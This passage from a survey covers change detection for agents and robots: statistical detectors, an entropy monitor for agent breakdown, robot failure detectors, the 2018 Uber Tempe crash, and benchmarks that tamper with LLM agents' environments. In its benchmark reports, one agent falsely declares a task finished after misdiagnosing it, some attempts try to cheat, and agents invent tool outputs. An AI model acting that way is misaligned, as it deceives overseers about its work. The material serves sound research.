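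Their remedy resembles CUSUM's reset: they start a new bet at every step and combine the results, so that later bets don't carry earlier losses. If γ is the required mean time to a false alarm, the detection delay approaches log γ / D, the same as for a CUSUM detector given both distributions. In one of their simulations, a version with a lifetime guarantee detected the changes that came latest about 350 times as fast as the older method.

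These results assume independent observations and a change that comes late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no comparable optimality is possible for a change at a fixed early time, because the new data eventually outnumber the old and start to look normal. An agent whose tool degrades at step 8 has only seven normal results to compare with. Logs from earlier runs would help if the tool behaved the same way then.

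*Betting on Moments* (2026) uses polynomial betting functions that detect changes in spread and skewness as well as in the average. One version takes constant time per step. The method could help detect when a tool's response times become erratic while their average stays the same.

### Gradual change over many runs

Some changes have no clear starting point, such as a camera lens getting dirtier each day or the light fading over an afternoon. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to detect such drift by predicting which of two images is more recent. A network can do better than chance only if something has changed.

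At each step, they paired a new image with a random one from a set of earlier images held back from training. A correct guess multiplied the running score by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, and a score of 100 triggered an alarm. This threshold again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. They then added the new image to the training data and trained the network a little more, which took less than two seconds on a laptop.

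The main test used a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxied along a runway as day turned to night. Over 100 trials, recency prediction raised its first alarm after 14.45 steps on average and never missed the change. A conformal martingale that compared the raw images took 161.18 steps on average and missed the change 34 times, while one that compared features from a trained network took 37.44 steps and missed it once. Recency prediction needs at least 13 correct guesses to reach the alarm threshold of 100, so its average delay was close to the minimum possible. In 300 trials without a change, it raised two false alarms.

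Luo and colleagues also ran the method on a floating robot that used a camera to steer towards a docking target. After each attempt, they covered a little more of the target with white strips. The method raised an alarm at attempt 21, nine attempts before the robot failed to dock. Neither conformal method raised an alarm before the failure.

However, each "step" in these results is an entire run. Luo and colleagues took one image per taxi run because images from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. They say the method isn't meant to trigger a safety intervention within a run. It is better suited to a company that can pool one observation from each trip its delivery robots make than to a single robot on its way to the clinic.

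The drift in these tests also began as soon as monitoring did. If it had begun after 100 uneventful runs, the score would typically have shrunk to about six millionths by the method's own formula, and an alarm would have taken 44 correct guesses in a row instead of 13. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas address this weakness with restarts, and their method can also learn its strangeness score from the data. They prove that the likelihood ratio between new and old data is the only score that loses no information. A network trained to tell new images from old ones approximates that ratio, which may be why it beat the distance scores so clearly. Their own evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations.

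### When the agent's actions alter the data

An agent's own actions partly determine what it observes, and most of these methods don't account for this. Suppose the lookup tool is down for ten seconds and the agent retries four times during the outage. CUSUM treats the four failures as independent and raises an alarm about a lasting change, although the agent has observed only one short outage. Spacing out the retries, or counting them as one observation, avoids this false alarm.

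The agent may also change what it asks for. If it does the simple addresses first and the foreign ones last, the failure rate will rise even though the tool has not changed. A designer can correct for this by using separate probabilities for each type of request, so that CUSUM compares each result with what was normal for that type. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that algorithms for dependent observations can also reach the theoretical limit on delay as false alarms become rare, but they need a model of the dependence. Robots can learn such a model and monitor its prediction errors, or the disagreement among several models, as the next section explains.

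An agent that abandons a tool stops receiving data about it, so it can't find out if the tool has improved. The same problem arises in bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picks. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the run-length algorithm to an agent's own rewards in such tasks. An occasional test call to the abandoned lookup tool would provide the missing evidence, though each call would use a step.

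Guarantees against false alarms may fail for similar reasons. A correction to the *WATCH* paper added a condition, missing from earlier versions, that each observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three observations. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, but agents often break the condition. An agent that retries after a failure and moves on after a success chooses its next call based on the latest result, so what it observes next depends on the order of earlier results.

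### Changes that the plan can ignore

Many real changes don't affect the plan. A bridge closure, for example, doesn't matter to a robot that takes the tunnel. Prinster and colleagues designed *WATCH* to tolerate harmless changes in the inputs of deployed prediction models. It runs two martingales, one of which monitors only the inputs. When that one grows large enough, the system estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and gives more weight to the old data that resemble the new. The main martingale raises an alarm only if the scores still look wrong after this adjustment. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. If both have grown large, the inputs have probably changed too much for the adjustment to work.

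In a test on medical-expenditure data, the standard martingale raised an alarm after a mild change in the inputs, although the prediction intervals remained reliable. *WATCH* adjusted to the change and raised no alarm. On three data sets with harmful changes, it took an average of between 116 and 190 observations to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked prediction errors directly. A delay of 116 to 190 observations is short for a hospital model used on thousands of patients, but far too long for an agent that makes 15 tool calls.

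Which changes a conformal detector can find depends on its strangeness score. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers in which the first helps to predict the second. The score measured how well the second number fitted the prediction. When the averages moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the relation between the numbers broke and the martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. Moving the averages to (20, 10) instead preserved the relation, and the martingale did not grow, although the new data formed a completely separate cluster. The predictions also remained valid.

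This insensitivity is useful to an agent if the score tracks what the plan depends on, and dangerous otherwise. Goal regression can guide the choice of score because it lists the conditions that the rest of the plan still needs. Even a relevant alarm doesn't determine what the agent should do next. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, deliberately leaves the response as a separate design choice.

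### Monitoring the agent's tool calls

Another approach is to look for signs of trouble in the agent's own behaviour. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose a monitor for what they call meltdown, when a language-model agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent tool outputs. (Pass@1, in the title, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt.) The monitor needs only the names of the tools that the agent calls. It calculates the entropy of the last five calls:

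H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The entropy ranges from 0, when all five calls go to one tool, to 2.32 bits, when each goes to a different tool. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set these thresholds from 1,590 runs on short tasks.

Entropy can take only a few values over five calls. Two calls to each of two tools and one to a third give 1.52 bits, while two calls to one tool and one to each of three others give 1.92. The threshold therefore triggers an alarm when the last five calls include at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests meets that condition while doing ordinary work. An agent that repeatedly calls the same search tool has an entropy of zero and triggers no alarm, although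 looping is part of the definition of meltdown. A separate rule in the experiment did stop agents that repeated a call with identical arguments.

Khanal and colleagues applied the monitor to ten open-weight models in a study of 396 tasks and 23,392 runs. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, it raised an alarm in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5. For the other eight models, the rate was between 0% and 4%. Yet DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest scores for partial completion of these tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox of ambition, in which stronger models try more complicated strategies that sometimes become unmanageable. A simpler explanation is that good work on a long task often uses several tools in quick succession.

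The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, because they don't include the monitor's accuracy. The paper describes a plan to compare the alarms with 50 runs labelled by hand, but leaves the table for precision and recall empty and defers the labelling to future work. The 19% is therefore a rate of alarms, and nobody has established how many were real breakdowns. The tasks also didn't include deliberate changes to the environment, so the study doesn't show whether the entropy rises after a mid-task shift.

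Khanal and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by saving the agent's progress and restarting the agent with a fresh context, but they haven't tested this. If a tool has changed, the restarted agent will encounter the changed tool again and may have lost its record of the earlier failures.

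## Recognising unfamiliar situations in robots and vehicles

Research on robustness to distribution shift usually measures accuracy on altered test data. For example, researchers train a network to recognise road signs in clear weather, test it on pictures taken in fog and report how many more signs it gets wrong. In such a test, a wrong answer has no effect on the next picture, whereas a car's mistakes affect what it sees next. If the car steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from a position a good driver would seldom be in.

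Driving tests can miss this problem too. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) point out that entrants to the CARLA Challenge, a standard driving-simulator test, could train on the same traffic scenarios they would later face. Two leading systems trained in one simulated town completed almost every route in another. They completed only 8% and 20% of runs in roundabouts, which neither system had encountered in training.

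### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how its errors add up in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the network picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, measured on situations from the expert's recordings. After its first mistake it may be in a situation that no recording covers, where ε no longer applies. In the worst case, every later action is also wrong. A first mistake at step t of a T-step task then costs T − t + 1 wrong actions, and the expected total is at most:

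ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε · T(T + 1)/2

The expected number of wrong actions can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. With a mistake rate ε of one per 10,000 steps, it is up to 0.5 for a 100-step task and up to 50 for a 1,000-step task. If the network always recovered at once, these figures would be 0.01 and 0.1. Test accuracy measures only ε, so it is the same whether or not the network recovers.

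Real controllers usually do better than the worst case, since a car that drifts in its lane can often steer back. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a method for teaching such recoveries. The network drives, the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and the network is retrained on those answers. If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the total error grows roughly in proportion to T. But DAgger covers only situations that arise during training. A mid-task shift can put the robot in a situation that neither it nor the expert has encountered, so the robot also needs a way to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

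One simple approach is to record where a robot has performed poorly. Paudel describes a 2018 system by Gurău and colleagues that recorded how well a robot detected pedestrians at each location. If the robot had done poorly at its current location, or at a place that looked similar, a person took over the driving. This helps with known trouble spots, but not with a situation that resembles nothing in the record.

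### Disagreement among several models

Filos and colleagues train several networks on the same driving demonstrations and compare their judgements. Each network k looks at a scene x and calculates qₖ(y | x), the likelihood that an expert would drive path y. On familiar roads, the training data largely determine the answer, so the networks agree. In a strange scene, each network extrapolates in its own way. The variance of their log-likelihoods therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

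u(y) = Varₖ [ log qₖ(y | x) ]

A moving car must still choose a path, however unfamiliar the scene. Robust imitative planning, or RIP, chooses the path whose lowest score is highest:

y* = arg max over y of minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

The full version adds a term for ending near the destination. Suppose the delivery robot meets its first roundabout, and three networks give these log-likelihoods to three paths:

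| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Into oncoming traffic | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Slowly round the island | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0.2 |

Network 1 alone would drive over the island, and network 2 alone would drive into the traffic. RIP goes round, because no network gives that path a very low score.

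Filos and colleagues trained their networks on recordings of the simulator's autopilot in one town, then tested them on road layouts missing from the recordings. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, using the average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
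| RIP, using the lowest score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

For each planner, they also collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked at the planner's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. RIP's variance was a useful warning sign, but the single network's likelihood was not.

The better version of RIP still failed in 58% of the roundabout runs. In some published examples, it detects that a scene is unfamiliar but then fails to find a safe path. Worst-case planning can only choose the path rated least bad by networks that were not trained on roundabouts. A version that chose from 64 good paths stored in advance ran 20 times as fast and did just as well on familiar roads, but was no use on new ones.

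An extension called AdaRIP hands control to an expert whenever the variance exceeds a threshold, then retrains the networks on what the expert did. Its success rate rose with more demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that it needs many of them and may forget what it learned before. The expert must also take over immediately, which the simulator's autopilot could do, but a person might not react in time.

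### Prediction errors from a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after an action. A planner can try out many sequences of actions in the model, carry out the start of the best one, and then plan again. The robot can also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens.

*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can miss a change if it relies on the total size of its prediction error. The paper studies actuation shifts, in which a robot moves differently from how it was told to, for instance because a joint has slipped. Such a shift can reduce the prediction error. A weakened motor, for example, moves the arm less, so there is less movement to predict. A shift may also happen to cancel an error the prediction model already had.

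Their method, ACTUS, uses the direction of the error instead. For each kind of shift it considers, such as a rotation or a loss of strength, it calculates how a small shift would move the prediction, then checks whether the actual errors point the same way.

Suppose a robot's model calculates that rotating its movements by one degree would move its hand 2 mm to the left of the predicted position, and that random errors have a standard deviation of 10 mm. A single miss of 20 mm to the left could be chance, but if the hand lands 20 mm to the left on average over 25 movements, the best estimate is a rotation of 10 degrees, with a standard error of one degree.

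ACTUS does the same calculation with many numbers at once. Let r be the difference between observation and prediction, J the effect of a small shift on the prediction, and C the covariance of the model's usual errors. The method adds up two quantities over all the movements:

S = Σ Jᵀ C⁻¹ r, and F = Σ Jᵀ C⁻¹ J

ACTUS estimates the shift as F⁻¹S and recalculates it five times to refine it. It raises an alarm when SᵀF⁻¹S, scaled to allow for the model's ordinary errors, passes a threshold. In the example, S is 10, F is 1 and the alarm score before scaling is 100. After an alarm, the planner applies the reverse of the estimated shift to every command. If the arm moves 10 degrees to the left of each command, the planner aims 10 degrees to the right. The world model's weights stay frozen throughout.

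Li and colleagues tested ACTUS on two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube, where shifts reduced success. The best possible comparison is a planner that learns the true shift at the point where ACTUS can first react.

| Planner | Block pushing | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 87.3% | 52.0% |
| Shift, no correction | 65.0% | 37.8% |
| Shift, ACTUS | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| Shift, told the true shift after the first block of actions | 86.4% | 44.0% |

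ACTUS recovered 21.2 of the 22.3 points lost in block pushing, but only 5.4 of the 14.2 lost with the cube. The rest of the cube loss came mainly from late correction and limits on the commands the robot could accept. Five rival methods that retrained the world model or added small trainable modules during the test gained at most 2.3 points, and four did worse than making no correction. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods treat the faulty arm as a fault in the model.

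Researchers introduced a 10-degree error at the base joint of a real robot arm that the joint's sensor did not register. ACTUS estimated the error at 10.1 degrees using the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about as small as the arm's normal variation.

These results depend on combining evidence from many episodes. In the main tests, ACTUS used data from 50 episodes with the same shift, and most shifts were present from the start. A single robot working through cube episodes in sequence needed up to sixteen to get 86% of the benefit of knowing the shift. Li and colleagues also tested block pushing with shifts that developed or appeared partway through an episode. When the arm gradually lost strength, an estimate that gave more weight to recent evidence recovered 26.6 points, compared with 12.0 for the standard estimate.

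Waiting for an alarm before correcting proved important. Correcting from the start improved performance by less than a point when there was a shift, but reduced it by 7.5 points on the cube task when there wasn't. The method corrects only the kinds of shift its designers listed. It can flag other errors but can't correct them, so it couldn't adjust for a closed bridge.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

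Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, often several steps at a time. Researchers have proposed various detectors that warn when such a robot is about to fail.

Some detectors examine the policy's commands. STAC, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes, measures how much the policy's intended actions change from one moment to the next, since conflicting intentions can lead to a collision. *ActProbe* (2026) claims that the consistency of the commands over time and their size are enough to detect failures. Other detectors, such as RND, look for departures from successful runs. FIPER combines that approach with a measure of uncertainty about actions, and SAFE learns to recognise failure from the policy's internal activity.

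*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector with two parts. One estimates risk from the current image. The other predicts how the scene will look after the next few proposed commands and estimates the risk in that predicted scene. Both learn from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures, with the target risk in a failed run rising steadily from 0 to 1. The detector raises an alarm if either estimate crosses its threshold.

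Liu and colleagues compared these detectors on a policy called π₀, which completed about 80% of its runs on ten simulated household tasks. The approximate rates below are calculated from their published averages for accuracy, alarm time and a combined score.

| Detector | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Average time of the alarm in those failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
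| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 16% of the way through |
| STAC | 94% | 79% | 19% |
| RND | 84% | 9% | 29% |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 43% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 84% | 11% | 26% |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 22% |

Diff-DAgger, which also measures uncertainty about actions, gives the earliest warnings, but it warns in nearly every run. ReAP has the fewest false alarms but misses more failures than SAFE. The test included only about 30 failed runs, so a gap of a few percentage points is one or two runs.

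Performance also varies with the policy. By the same calculation, ReAP has a detection rate of 81% on the OpenVLA policy, with false alarms in 27% of successful runs, and 86% on π₀.₅, with false alarms in 29%. If the robot stopped at every alarm, it would interrupt more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

An alarm a fifth of the way through a run may come before anything has visibly gone wrong, possibly because the detector partly recognises difficult tasks. In the tests with π₀.₅, success rates for individual tasks ranged from 20% to 72.5%, so a detector could beat chance by raising an alarm on every hard task. ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, was between 77% and 87% on familiar tasks and fell to 68% on tasks missing from its training data. Guessing would give 50%. But task difficulty can't be the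 whole explanation, because tests on a real robot with a separate detector for each task still gave balanced accuracies of 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates.

In the real-robot tests, alarms were recorded but not acted on, so the results don't show whether a warning would have helped the robot complete the task. The failures also came from the policies' own limitations, and no one deliberately changed anything partway through. These detectors would notice a mid-task change only if it produced the same signs of trouble as those failures.

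### When everything looks normal

Comparing several models works only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on the same data may all rely on the same misleading cue. Suppose that in every recorded drive, a flat grey surface ahead was road. After a flood, the water on the riverside street also looks flat and grey, and all of the delivery robot's networks recommend driving on. The variance between them is low, and worst-case planning picks the same path as any single network would. Adding more networks with the same training won't help, but a different kind of sensor might, since radar or a depth gauge doesn't depend on how the surface looks to a camera.

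An agent may also be right about its surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin. Varying the coin's position in a small share of the training levels made the problem much rarer.

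Most of the detectors above have little evidence of a problem in such a case. The agent's actions are consistent, its movements have their usual effects, and several agents with the same training might all run to the right. A detector that learned from the original levels could even treat reaching the end as a sign of success. Catching the error requires a separate check of the goal, such as whether the coin is still there.

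### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had interpreted her. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
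|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

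The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that type of object, such as following a lane. But whenever it changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's earlier positions, so each time it relabelled the woman, it ignored her recorded movement across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

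This resembles resetting a change detector to zero every time the evidence becomes confusing. The repeated relabelling, much like disagreement among several networks, was a sign that the software could not reliably identify what its sensors detected, but the system was not designed to slow down in response.

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then its planned swerve was no longer possible, and avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than it was allowed to use. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator received no alert when this period began. Until about a second before impact, she had been looking down towards where her phone was streaming a television show.

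After the one-second delay, the rules allowed full automatic braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, which was a reasonable concern for a car in traffic. But the delay used up most of the remaining time and relied on an operator who had no warning that the car was waiting for her to act.

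Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded. Uber's software switched that system off while driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

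The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

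## How language-model agents respond to evidence of a change

A language-model agent usually keeps its record of what has happened, unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which stopped using the record of where the pedestrian had been whenever it relabelled her. Each command the agent runs and each output it receives goes into its context, the text that the model reads before choosing its next step. An error message from twenty commands ago is therefore normally still there, but the agent may not act on it. Three groups of researchers have tested whether agents act on such evidence by tampering with their surroundings. Singh and colleagues broke something the agent needed, Hui and colleagues disrupted tasks halfway through, and Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, left the answer in the agent's folder.

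### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues' method, AGNI ("assumption-guided novelty injection"), starts from a task that an agent can already do. In one example, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs a language model.

1. **Run the original task.** GPT-5.5 attempts it eight times. AGNI drops the task unless at least one attempt passes the grading script.
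2. **Extract the assumptions.** GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and a reference solution and lists what they relied on. Here they relied on nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes.
3. **Propose changes.** For each relevant category, such as permissions or available tools, GPT-5.5 suggests five changes that would make an assumption false. AGNI discards near-duplicates and changes that seem unlikely to affect the agent's behaviour.
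4. **Build the change.** GPT-5.5 edits the environment and writes a new reference solution. In the example, it adds a fake nohup that refuses to launch the server. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
5. **Test the result.** The old reference solution must fail, the new one must pass, and GPT-5.5 must solve the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts.
6. **Check the behaviour.** GPT-5.5 reads those attempts. AGNI rejects the task if any successful attempt did not adapt to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat.

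GPT-5.4-mini ran into the fake nohup in two published runs. In one, it read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. In the other, it got the same error, kept trying to launch the server with nohup, and failed all three of the task's tests.

The final collection has 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, from three existing sets of command-line problems: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each version five times. This table shows their success rates before and after the change.

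| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
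| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the adaptation gap. The gap needs to be read alongside the original score, because a model that starts with a low score has fewer successes to lose. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 both have a gap of about 22 points, but GPT-5.5 lost less than a quarter of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost more than two thirds.

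An agent's success on the original tasks does not reliably predict its success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but scored more than 12 points lower than both on the changed versions.

AGNI keeps only changes that make the old reference solution fail, so these drops measure how well agents cope with such changes, not how much trouble ordinary software updates cause. Most updates probably leave a given plan intact. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of AGNI's changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility.

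### Noticing a change and finding its cause

Singh and colleagues reran the Endless Terminals tasks with the change described in the instructions, but with no advice on how to handle it, to separate detecting a change from adapting to it. The description recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. (If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, a 70% recovery brings it back to 81%.) The agents evidently had the skills to complete most of the tasks that the change had caused them to fail.

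An agent that is told of a change in advance, however, doesn't have to notice it or work out its cause, and never starts on a plan that it must later abandon. The stage labels, which GPT-5.5 assigned, show where agents failed when they weren't told of a change. An agent "recognises" a change if it treats the evidence as unexpected. It "diagnoses" the change if it identifies the altered condition well enough to respond. It "revises" its strategy only if a new approach gets past the obstacle.

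| Share of runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Grok-4.20's score drops by about 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, 8 between diagnosis and revision, and 12 between revision and completion. Its main weakness in these tasks was therefore working out what had gone wrong. Grok-4.20 may also have tried a new approach in some of the runs outside the 47.1% revision rate, because failed attempts count as no revision.

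In a task about repairing pip, the program that installs Python packages, AGNI added a configuration setting that stops pip from searching for packages. In two runs, GPT-OSS-120B repaired pip and then found that pip still couldn't install anything. In the first run, it inspected the configuration, removed the setting and installed a package. In the second, it misdiagnosed the problem, blaming the version of Python without checking, and declared the job finished.

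Agents that don't find the cause of a failure often try the same thing again. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variation of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, it retried again in its next step 45% of the time. Every model also did better when it diagnosed the cause. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of tasks when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, and 20% when it revised without one. Some of that difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to work around.

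The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%, though Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. Still, the lack of reasoning can't fully explain Grok-4.20's result, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

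### One model in every role

GPT-5.5, one of the seven models tested, also proposed and built the changes, helped decide which to keep, and labelled the stages. This could have helped or hurt its results. GPT-5.5 solved every changed task in the collection at least once in eight attempts during construction, but Mistral-Large-3 may be unable to solve many of them. AGNI also removed tasks on which GPT-5.5 tried to cheat, but did not check for cheating by the other models when filtering tasks.

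On the other hand, the changes target assumptions GPT-5.5 made in its own runs, although the other models seem to share most of them. Any advantage GPT-5.5 had was also too small to put it ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

The success rates come from fixed grading scripts, so GPT-5.5's judgments couldn't alter them directly. The stage labels are more open to error, because GPT-5.5 credits an agent with a diagnosis only if the agent's visible reasoning, commands or outputs support it. A model running without reasoning writes less down, so it might understand a problem and get no credit for it. Singh and colleagues accept that their use of language models may introduce biases that their checks can't fully remove.

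### Disruptions in the middle of a task

The disruptions in Hui and colleagues' STT-Arena benchmark happen while the agent is working, unlike the changes in AGNI. Another model, Qwen-3.5-397B, wrote the benchmark's small simulated worlds as Python programs and added the disruptions to them.

In one example, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic. It creates a shipment, checks the clinic's opening hours, loads a refrigerated vehicle and sends it off. Then an emergency order shortens the clinic's hours. The agent learns of this only if it checks the hours again. If it does, it has to cancel the delivery and send the insulin by a faster vehicle.

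For each disruption, one agent wrote a plan that would have worked without it, and a second ran the plan to confirm that the disruption occurred on schedule and made the plan fail. Three people then reviewed the tasks. Of the final 227 tasks, 30 have no solution, and the agent should recognise this and tell the user. These are the success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Easy (71 tasks) | Medium (67) | Hard (59) | Impossible (30) | Overall |
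|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 35.39%. With 227 tasks, a score near 35% has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the top four means little. The impossible tasks also raise the overall scores. On the 197 solvable tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 33% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 27%.

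A low score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the disruptions, because the tasks might be hard anyway. Hui and colleagues therefore removed the disruptions, rewrote the success criteria to match, and tested four models on the static version. All four did better, and their ranking was substantially different. Four models are too few to establish much about rankings, but the reversals in the AGNI results also support the conclusion that models rank differently with and without disruptions.

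Some low scores may also come from faulty tasks. In the published materials for the insulin example, the clinic closes at noon in the plan for the disruption but at ten in the notes for the simulated user, whom the agent can question. The example illustrates how Hui and colleagues built the tasks, and their reviewers may have fixed or removed such contradictions before the final version. The best model solved fewer than half the tasks even with eight attempts at each, which could mean that the tasks are very hard or that some are broken.

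The models coped fairly well with an expired booking window or a vehicle that had moved to another depot, but did badly when priorities changed order or when an outage in one place disrupted supplies in another. In those cases the first visible symptom may be several steps from its cause, which would make diagnosis harder, as in the AGNI runs.

Hui and colleagues give an example of each of the three recurring errors in their failed runs:

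- **Acting on an outdated state.** In one run, the agent kept retrying a route after it had become blocked, instead of checking the current state of the roads.
- **Misdiagnosis.** An agent mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to repair it.
- **No final check.** An agent reassigned resources to cover a shortage but never checked whether they met the full demand.

They call the first of the three errors dominant but don't give counts for any of them. Their account of misdiagnosis fits the AGNI results well, including cases where agents treat a firm refusal as a temporary glitch.

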